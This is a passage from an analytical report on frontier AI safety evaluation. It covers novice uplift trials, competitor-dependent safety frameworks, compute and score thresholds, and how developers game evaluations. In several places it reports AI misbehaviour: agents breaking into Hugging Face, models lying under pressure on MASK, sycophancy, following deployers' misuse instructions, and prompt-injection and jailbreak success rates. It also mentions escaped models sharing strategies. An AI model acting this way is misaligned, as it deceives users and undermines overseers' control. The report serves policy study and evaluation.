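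*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial with a different result. The research group Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

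This doesn't prove that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the range makes a very large effect unlikely, which surprised most of the experts and forecasters, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

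The result was soon out of date. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and it proposes holding such trials about twice a year. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 did better. The novices therefore faced two obstacles, their own lack of practical skill and the models' wrong advice, and the second is shrinking.

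In the latest large trial of novices, Amazon had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group used an unreleased model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

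Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and it reports that the new version stayed below the thresholds. In the chemical scenarios, experts rated 69% of the model's instructions as expert-level or better, yet there was no material uplift. An absolute measure and a relative one thus gave opposite impressions of the same model. Amazon's rule also lets a model pass unless the tests show danger. With 35 to 49 people in each group for each type of weapon, a real but moderate effect could easily fall short on one of the required tests, and the model would pass.

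Uplift also depends on who is using the model. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a state laboratory's from 60% to 70%. The novice's chance triples while the laboratory's rises by only a sixth, but the laboratory has the larger absolute gain, at ten percentage points against two. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about well-resourced groups and recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, so the 4.16 and the 1.42 above do not measure the same quantity.

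### When the control group has AI too

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results. A control group that "only uses the internet" may therefore be using AI, and this makes the measured uplift smaller. Suppose 30% of people succeed with a new model:

| Control group's tools | Control group's success | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without AI | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
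| Search with AI answers | 18% | 12 points | 1.7 |
| Last year's chatbot | 27% | 3 points | 1.1 |

The new model is equally helpful in every row. Secret use of the new model by the control group has the same effect. If 40% of the people in the top row's control group did this and got the model's full benefit, the group's success rate would also be 18%.

Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the control group's devices and on the network. In the exit survey, only 4 of the 76 people admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Amazon says its control group used "a traditional search engine", but it is unclear from that description alone whether AI summaries appeared.

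A developer who wants to know what one more model would change should let the control group use AI search, because attackers today already have it. But it is a mistake to compare the result with a threshold written for a world without AI. If a developer repeated the trial every year and gave the control group whatever search tools were standard at the time, it could report a shrinking uplift while both groups became steadily better at making weapons.

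Publishing both groups' success rates, as Hong and colleagues do, exposes this and lets later researchers reuse the control group's results. METR counts a baseline for novice ability among the trial's main results. That baseline, 6.6%, will not change as search engines improve, so a future trial could compare its AI group with it, provided the tasks, the time allowed and the kind of participants were the same.

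## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

A developer can use marginal risk to decide how strongly to safeguard a model, as well as whether to release it. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, the developer can argue that strong safeguards on its own model would prevent little harm. GovAI found stated or implied comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025.

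### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's clause, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, is the most detailed. It covers the case where another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area such as biology, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on four conditions:

1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
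2. It acknowledges the change publicly.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but it may still lower the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

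Meta's danger threshold takes competitors' models into account. Under its February 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that would let an attacker cause the same catastrophe. The attacker could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model is critical. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Amazon considers whether a model offers material help beyond public research and existing tools, and those tools might include other companies' models.

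### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had done so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

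Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that before Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company started from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to the policy sets out three scenarios, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats word for word.

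| Scenario | What Anthropic must have | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
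| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the automated-research threshold described earlier.

Some promises apply whatever competitors do. To keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections, such as filters, access controls and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. It will describe its monitoring of models that could sabotage important work. Once it crosses the automated-research threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and publish risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends that the whole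 industry adopt security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but says it "cannot commit to following" this recommendation alone. Some of the unconditional plans come from a roadmap whose goals Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

The two promises to delay leave a large gap. If a competitor is close behind and can't show that its model is safe, Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all strong on safety, so neither promise requires it to delay. This is probably the most dangerous situation, since two or more companies are racing and at least one may be careless. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it has stated explicitly since April 2026, and it now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

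The promise for a company in the lead also ends when the company loses that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make its safeguards adequate, it could resume development before they were ready.

These clauses may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met it. The appendix covers models that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop", so whether it applies depends on how soon the expected models arrive. The filing doesn't give a date, and Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

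### Three companies under the same rules

Suppose that companies A, B and C have equally capable models and that blocking 95% of dangerous requests is enough for a strong safety argument, but A blocks only 90%. The table shows what A would have to do under Anthropic's rule for strong competitors and under its upleveling rule.

| B blocks | C blocks | If all competitors are strong, match them | Match any better safeguard |
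|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | A must delay until it matches them | A tries to reach 99% |
| 99% | 94% | No duty | A tries to reach 99% |
| 99% | 0% | No duty | A tries to reach 99% |
| 94% | 94% | No duty | A tries to reach 94% |

When C slips from 96% to 94%, A no longer has to delay, even though B hasn't changed and A is still the weakest of the three. The weakest competitor therefore controls this duty. (When the duty does apply, it is unclear whether A must match B or only C, because Anthropic refers to the competitors' "overall risk reduction posture".)

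More competitors make the duty less likely to apply. If each has an independent 80% chance of convincing A that it is strong, the duty applies 64% of the time with two competitors, 33% with five and 11% with ten. A safe but secretive competitor prevents the duty from applying, just as a careless one does, because A needs evidence.

If all three companies adopted this rule while blocking 99%, each would have to keep its safeguards strong as long as the others did. But if all three started at 90%, the rule wouldn't require any of them to improve.

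Under the upleveling rule, the strongest competitor sets A's target, so one company at 99% is enough to give A a target, however careless C is. If everyone followed the rule for every kind of safeguard, the industry would approach Stelling and colleagues' "peer ceiling", which was only about half of their standard. If B weakens its filter from 99% to 91%, A's target also falls to 91%. A can also avoid the duty by showing that the better safeguard would cost it more than it cost B.

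OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. If A blocks 99% of dangerous requests and C blocks 70%, A could lower its rate to 71%, letting through 29% of dangerous requests instead of 1%, and still be "more protective" than C. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this.

The two companies also treat missing information differently. OpenAI has to confirm a competitor's weakness before it may lower its safeguards, so the safeguards stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence of its competitors' strength or of its own lead, which gives it little reason to look hard for that evidence.

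### What a company would have to know

To justify weaker safeguards, GovAI argues, a company has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the relevant danger threshold.
2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find it hard to establish whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that the question can remain open even with good access. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data, but could conclude only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the automated-research threshold.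 As Zinner reports, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. A competitor would have to make the same judgement from press releases and system cards, which may exaggerate what a model can do.

Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A company may keep them secret, and some, such as precautions taken before release, don't show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also get equal protection from different methods. GovAI says that companies also appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards.

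If a company had an 80% chance of being right about each of the three points, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all of them only 51% of the time. In practice its errors would probably be biased in the same direction, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate a competitor's model and underrate the competitor's safeguards. Both mistakes would let it spend less on its own safeguards.

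### When weaker safeguards add no risk

GovAI lists three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

| Condition | Why it may fail | GovAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the competitor's risky model | Its dangerous abilities may not be public | Questionable |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | An open model may need hardware and technical skill | Questionable |
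| Using both models together gives no extra help | The models may have different strengths | Unlikely |

Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt. Sixty know only A's famous model, which blocks 99% of attempts, and forty use C's obscure one, which blocks 70%. On average, 12.6 attempts succeed. If A lowers its block rate to 71%, the number rises to 29.4. But if all 100 attackers knew about C's model and could easily use it, they would all choose it, and 30 attempts would succeed whether A blocked 99% or 71%. The companies' argument is correct in that case, but it assumes that attackers are well informed and have no loyalty to a familiar product.

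Even then, attackers might combine the models. If A's model is better at technical design and C's is better at planning, someone with access to both could do more than with either alone, so safeguards on A's model would still be useful after C's release.

The argument fails more clearly for accidents, because people harmed by one company's chatbot don't seek out the least safe model on the market. GovAI mentions bad health advice, encouragement of delusions and help with suicide. Suppose C has 10 million users and its model seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, while A has 100 million users and its model seriously harms 1 in 100,000. Each company's model harms 1,000 people. If A adopts C's standard, its model harms 10,000, and the total rises from 2,000 to 11,000.

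The risk of losing control of an AI system adds up across companies, like the pandemic risk from careless laboratories in the earlier example. If two companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. If one company had reduced its own chance to 0.1% and then relaxed to its competitor's 1%, it would nearly double the total risk, from 1.1% to 1.99%. GovAI warns that several escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, in which case these figures would understate the danger because they treat the models as independent.

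A competitor's weak safeguards are a much better excuse for some risks than for others. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out most changes that would increase accidents, if the company applies it honestly. But OpenAI's framework gives no number for "meaningfully", and Anthropic's old clause gave none for "small".

### How standards could fall

GovAI describes a sudden and a gradual path to lower standards. In the sudden one, one careless company releases a dangerous model, and several others lower their safeguards at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. If three companies block 99%, 95% and 90% of dangerous requests and a newcomer blocks 40%, all three could drop to 41% and remain "more protective" than the newcomer. OpenAI included the "more protective" condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but although it prevents companies from undercutting the newcomer, it still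 lets them fall almost to the newcomer's level.

The gradual path is the risk creep described earlier, except that it comes from weaker safeguards rather than more capable models. GovAI thinks both paths are plausible unless a regulator intervenes or at least tracks the total risk.

Other industries use marginal risk, but GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel it offers is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many already work with the same virus. Those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI companies mostly are not.

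### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all developers held back, but any developer that held back alone would lose. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

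The argument for making commitments depend on competitors is stronger for pauses than for safeguards. A company that stops training new models may lose its lead within months. A company that keeps its filters on while a competitor removes them has some extra costs and loses some customers, but it can still develop models. Anthropic's policy roughly follows this distinction, since only its duties to delay depend on what competitors do, not its existing protections.

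In theory, a conditional promise can also solve the problem it responds to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If company A is careful only as long as company B is, B can't cheat and still benefit from A's restraint. This works only if each company can check what the other is doing. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It noted that companies can hide the training of a model far more easily than countries can hide missile silos.

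Another defence is that a promise a company can't keep may only encourage it to avoid admitting that the promise applies. Under the old policy, a finding that a model was dangerous could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop development, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. Williams and Freund report that he also stresses how much work the existing protections took and maintains that the highest level of security against theft isn't currently achievable.

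Williams and Freund of GovAI at first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more positively. They see three choices for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its marginal risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other safeguards. They prefer the last, partly because Anthropic now publishes risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. They also value the upleveling rule, which pushes standards up instead of down.

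### Objections to Anthropic's defence

Some critics lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought the old promise was binding. Defenders can point to the escape clause, which had made every commitment conditional in principle, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

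Critics also object that a pause could help solve the collective action problem. A company that badly hurt its own business by pausing would send a credible signal of danger, which might persuade governments to act. The reply is that there may be a long period when a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. A company that pauses during that period could lose its lead without changing any government's mind. Which side is right depends on how strong the evidence of danger is and how receptive governments are, so the question is hard to settle in a policy written years in advance.

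Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Since then, companies have held back on their own more than the theory would suggest. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026, after its agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses general release can keep developing models and using them internally, so it gives up less than it would under the pause that the old policy implied. But Anthropic's pause still weakens the claim that no company in this market can risk acting first.

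Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also believes that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Other companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

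Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's race to lead makes others race too, and that its "top" is still far from adequate. The low ceiling among peers supports the second objection, which also applies to the upleveling rule.

If the problem is collective, the obvious remedy is a law that binds every company, since it would not lapse because one competitor was careless. Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required. Amodei's November essay partly answers this criticism by proposing laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI.

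### Industry practice as the standard

Laws and codes can also depend on what competitors do. The EU's Code of Practice defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best for assessing and reducing large-scale risks at a given time. If providers came to accept weaker methods, the standard would weaken too. The code partly guards against this by requiring model evaluations to meet a higher standard, "state of the art", its term for research and technology that goes beyond best practice. A method that one laboratory has developed could therefore count as state of the art even if most companies ignore it.

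GovAI finds it less clear whether signatories may compare their safeguards directly with a competitor's. The code appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. It is uncertain whether a company may use the same reasoning for safeguards against harmful behaviour.

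An American court considered whether following industry practice is enough to show reasonable care in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case about tugboats. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

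By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be negligent for leaving out a cheap and effective safeguard even if every competitor left it out too. The developer could cite industry practice as evidence of care, but a court could reject that defence. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

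A developer that lowers its safeguards because of a competitor may be in a worse legal position than one that never had them. GovAI points out that the company can hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already recognised the danger and guarded against it. It might argue that the victim would have been harmed anyway, since other models offered the same help. GovAI compares this to a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

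## Absolute thresholds and how they are gamed

An absolute threshold is a fixed limit, so it doesn't loosen when a competitor becomes careless. Developers, lawmakers and researchers have set or proposed such thresholds for a model's score on a test, the amount of computation used to train it, and the probability that it will cause serious harm.

### A limit on a test score

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, used to publish the plainest limits of this kind. In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it reports when asked neutrally.

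Neither number appears in the latest version, which took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) now promises to apply "risk acceptance criteria" and make an overall judgement based on all the evidence, but it doesn't publish the criteria. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, still reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, which readers can't check without knowing the thresholds. AILuminate's published limit for its Excellent grade, 0.1% of responses, still applies.

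A model can meet a low limit on its violation rate and still allow a lot of harm. If users send it ten million hazardous requests a day and it answers 0.1% of them, that is 10,000 violations a day. If use doubles, so does the number of violations, and the model still meets the limit. To keep the number at 10,000, the rate would have to fall to 0.05%.

### A limit on training computation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition is relative, so a model could stop meeting it because a competitor released something better.

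Article 51 adds a fixed threshold that is easier to apply. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25, and its developer has to notify the European Commission.

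The developer could stop at 16 trillion tokens, and the model would be almost as capable. It could also train more efficiently. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, efficiency triples, so a model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations one year would take about 6.7 × 10^24 the next. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the presumption would no longer cover it. The threshold also covers models far behind the frontier, because it doesn't rise with the frontier as the definition does.

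The Act partly protects against both problems. Its recitals count computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so a developer can't escape the limit by moving work out of the main training run. The Commission can designate a model below the limit, and it can change the limit. A developer above the limit can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. These corrections require somebody to judge how capable the model is, the difficult task that the limit was supposed to avoid.

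### A limit on the probability of harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes limiting the probability of harm itself, as other dangerous industries already do. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect any failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

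The total risk a threshold allows depends on the unit it applies to as well as the number. If 400 reactors only just met the nuclear benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage every 25 years on average. Similarly, a limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 years for each AI model would allow one every 200 years if 50 models were in service.

Testing alone can't confirm probabilities this small. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. An aircraft maker would therefore need three billion flight hours without a disaster to support a rate of one disaster per billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

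The calculation depends on failures being independent, which is harder to establish for AI safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and the model behind it answers 1%. One dangerous request in 10,000 gets an answer if their failures are independent, but one in 100 does if both fail on the same cleverly worded requests.

### The reference hidden in a test

An absolute test score still depends on which prompts the evaluators select, how strict they make the judge and what kind of attacker they assume. These choices work much like a reference. As long as they stay fixed, other models can't change the score, but a limit such as "below 1%" has no clear meaning without them.

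The mix of prompts can decide whether a model passes, because easy prompts dilute the violation rate, as they do in a no-worse-than test. A model that answers 0.1% of openly harmful requests and 10% of disguised ones has an overall violation rate of 0.2% if 1% of the prompts are disguised, which meets a 1% limit, but 5.05% if half are, which does not.

This can happen by mistake. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the company's earlier refusal results had covered only the English prompts in a test meant to include six languages. The same card gave Grok 4 a score of 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using only the questions without images. Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave Grok 4 a score of 55% under the same test name, without mentioning that restriction. If the limit had been 58%, the same model would have been classified as dangerous based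 on the first score and safe based on the second.

The judges in K-Bench showed how much strictness matters, since they agreed on the ranking but not on whether any model was good enough.

The assumed attacker can matter even more. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them plainly and 20% when they tried to trick it. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. xAI's limit at the time was 1 in 20, and it didn't specify whether the questions should include an attack. (The model itself may have refused some questions that the filter missed, so these aren't final answer rates.)

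In jailbreak tests, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 0.04% of cases on xAI's standard set, 1.0% on a set of longer attacks and 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The highest rate is almost 100 times the lowest. Grok 4.5's rates were 0.73% on the standard set and 1.5% on StrongREJECT, so the new model improved on the standard set but got worse on StrongREJECT.

### When attack success rates can be compared

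Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack works better, because they compare unlike quantities or rely on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues use statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when two rates are comparable.

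The number of attempts is a simple example of an unlike quantity. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Two evaluators can therefore report very different success rates for the same model and attack if one allows a single attempt and the other allows 100.

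Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections and published the results for several numbers of attempts in the model's system card (November 2025).

| Attempts allowed | Reported success rate | Rate if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The model would pass a 5% limit with one attempt and fail it badly with ten. The last column shows that nobody could have calculated the later results from the first. Some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others, and over a third withstood 100 attempts.

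This unevenness can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose every attempt against model A has a 2% chance of success, whatever the target, while model B always fails on 4% of targets and never on the rest. With one attempt per target, attackers succeed twice as often against B. After 100 attempts per target, they have succeeded on 87% of targets against A and still only 4% against B, so B is much safer against persistent attackers. A limit on attack success should therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets, and evaluators should choose that number to match the threat.

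### What English hospitals did with their targets

The best evidence on how organisations respond to fixed limits comes from health care. From 2001, the government rated hospitals and ambulance services in England partly on whether they met targets, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some of their response times. One such service recorded a spike in responses at eight minutes followed by a sharp drop, as if staff had moved slightly late arrivals inside the limit. Services also differed in what share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening, from under 10% to over 50%, so meeting the target didn't mean the same thing everywhere.

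Other organisations met a target by shifting the harm elsewhere. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some left people waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours wouldn't start. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

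Bevan and Hood don't conclude that targets are useless. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in early 2004, and some of that improvement was surely real. But the government couldn't tell how much, because it had no systematic way to detect gaming.

They also describe two effects that don't require anyone to falsify data. In the threshold effect, a uniform target gives organisations no reason to exceed it, and may encourage the best ones to slip back towards it. The ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's performance. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason to hold back, because a good result makes their future target harder.

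Threshold effects and ratchet effects could both occur in AI. Suppose the limit is a 1% violation rate and a developer could achieve 0.2%. A permanent limit avoids the ratchet effect, but the developer can still save money by stopping at 0.9%. If a regulator instead resets the limit each year to the developer's latest result, a rate of 0.2% would leave the developer no room for error next year, so it may prefer to report 0.8%.

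### Results just inside the limit

Grok 4.1 had a dishonesty rate of 49% on MASK when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. Both rates were within xAI's 50% limit but higher than the 43% scored by its predecessor, Grok 4. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error at 49% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. To be confident of meeting the limit, a developer would have needed a measured rate of about 47% or less.

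xAI had no limit for sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user, and the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1.

Two results from one company don't show that it aimed for the limit. In the ambulance data, the evidence was an unnatural cluster among thousands of response times. Developers publish too few results for any one check, and they set their own limits, so a regulator would probably need internal test records to find such a pattern.

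### Easy tests, weak testing and training to the test

A developer that sets its own limit can choose an easy one. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that meeting xAI's limits was "little evidence of safety". A model could lie almost half the time under pressure on the MASK benchmark and still pass. MASK is also only loosely connected to whether people could lose control of a model, because it measures whether the model contradicts its stated beliefs when given a reason to.

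If a test measures a dangerous ability, a low score counts as a pass, so the developer benefits from testing badly. Failing to draw out what the model can do is known as weak elicitation. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each task scores 10% with one attempt per task, but 65% with ten independent attempts if one success is enough. Better tools, clearer instructions or extra training can raise the score further. OpenAI countered this problem by retraining gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before testing it, and xAI removes its usual safeguards when it measures dangerous abilities.

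Training to the test works in the other direction, on tests where the developer wants the model to refuse. xAI trains its models partly in environments designed to provoke bad behaviour, where an AI judge reduces the reward if it finds any. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training.

Grok 4.20's results are consistent with such narrow learning. The model complied with 0.00% of harmful requests in ordinary chats, after rounding, compared with 7% and 5% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. On AgentHarm, where the model works as an agent on tasks such as fraud, its violation rate was 30%, compared with 14% and 4% for the same two versions. Prompt injections succeeded in 33% of cases, up from 5% and 1%. The setups may have differed between the two model cards, and xAI suggests that one related weakness has a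 different cause, which is that Grok 4.20 more faithfully follows instructions from the businesses that deploy it, including instructions that encourage misuse. Under a limit that covered only chat, Grok 4.20 would still have counted as an improvement.

### Changing the limit or the rule

If a model fails to meet a limit, its developer can make an exception, change the scoring or remove the limit. xAI has done all three with its honesty limit, though not necessarily to help its models pass.

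| Model | Published limit | Reported dishonesty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | below 50% | 71.9% | xAI released it anyway |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | below 50% | 49% and 46% | – |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | below 50% | 27% | Modified version of MASK |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | none | 1.9% | Obvious role-play no longer counts as lying |

xAI justified releasing Grok Code Fast 1 by saying that people would use it for programming and not as a general assistant. As the LessWrong post points out, the limit contained no exception for particular uses.

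The change in scoring is easier to defend. Playing a role isn't lying, so a test that counts role-play as dishonesty overstates the problem. But readers can't tell from the table whether Grok became more honest. xAI also scored Grok 4.5 under the new rule, and it lied 0.67% of the time. Grok 4.6's rate of 1.9% is almost three times as high, even though it looks excellent beside the older results.

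Developers can also drop limits that they suggested in drafts. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) gave a score of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test as an example of a possible limit, well below the expert virologists' average. In December, xAI still listed the test among its benchmarks but set no limit on it.

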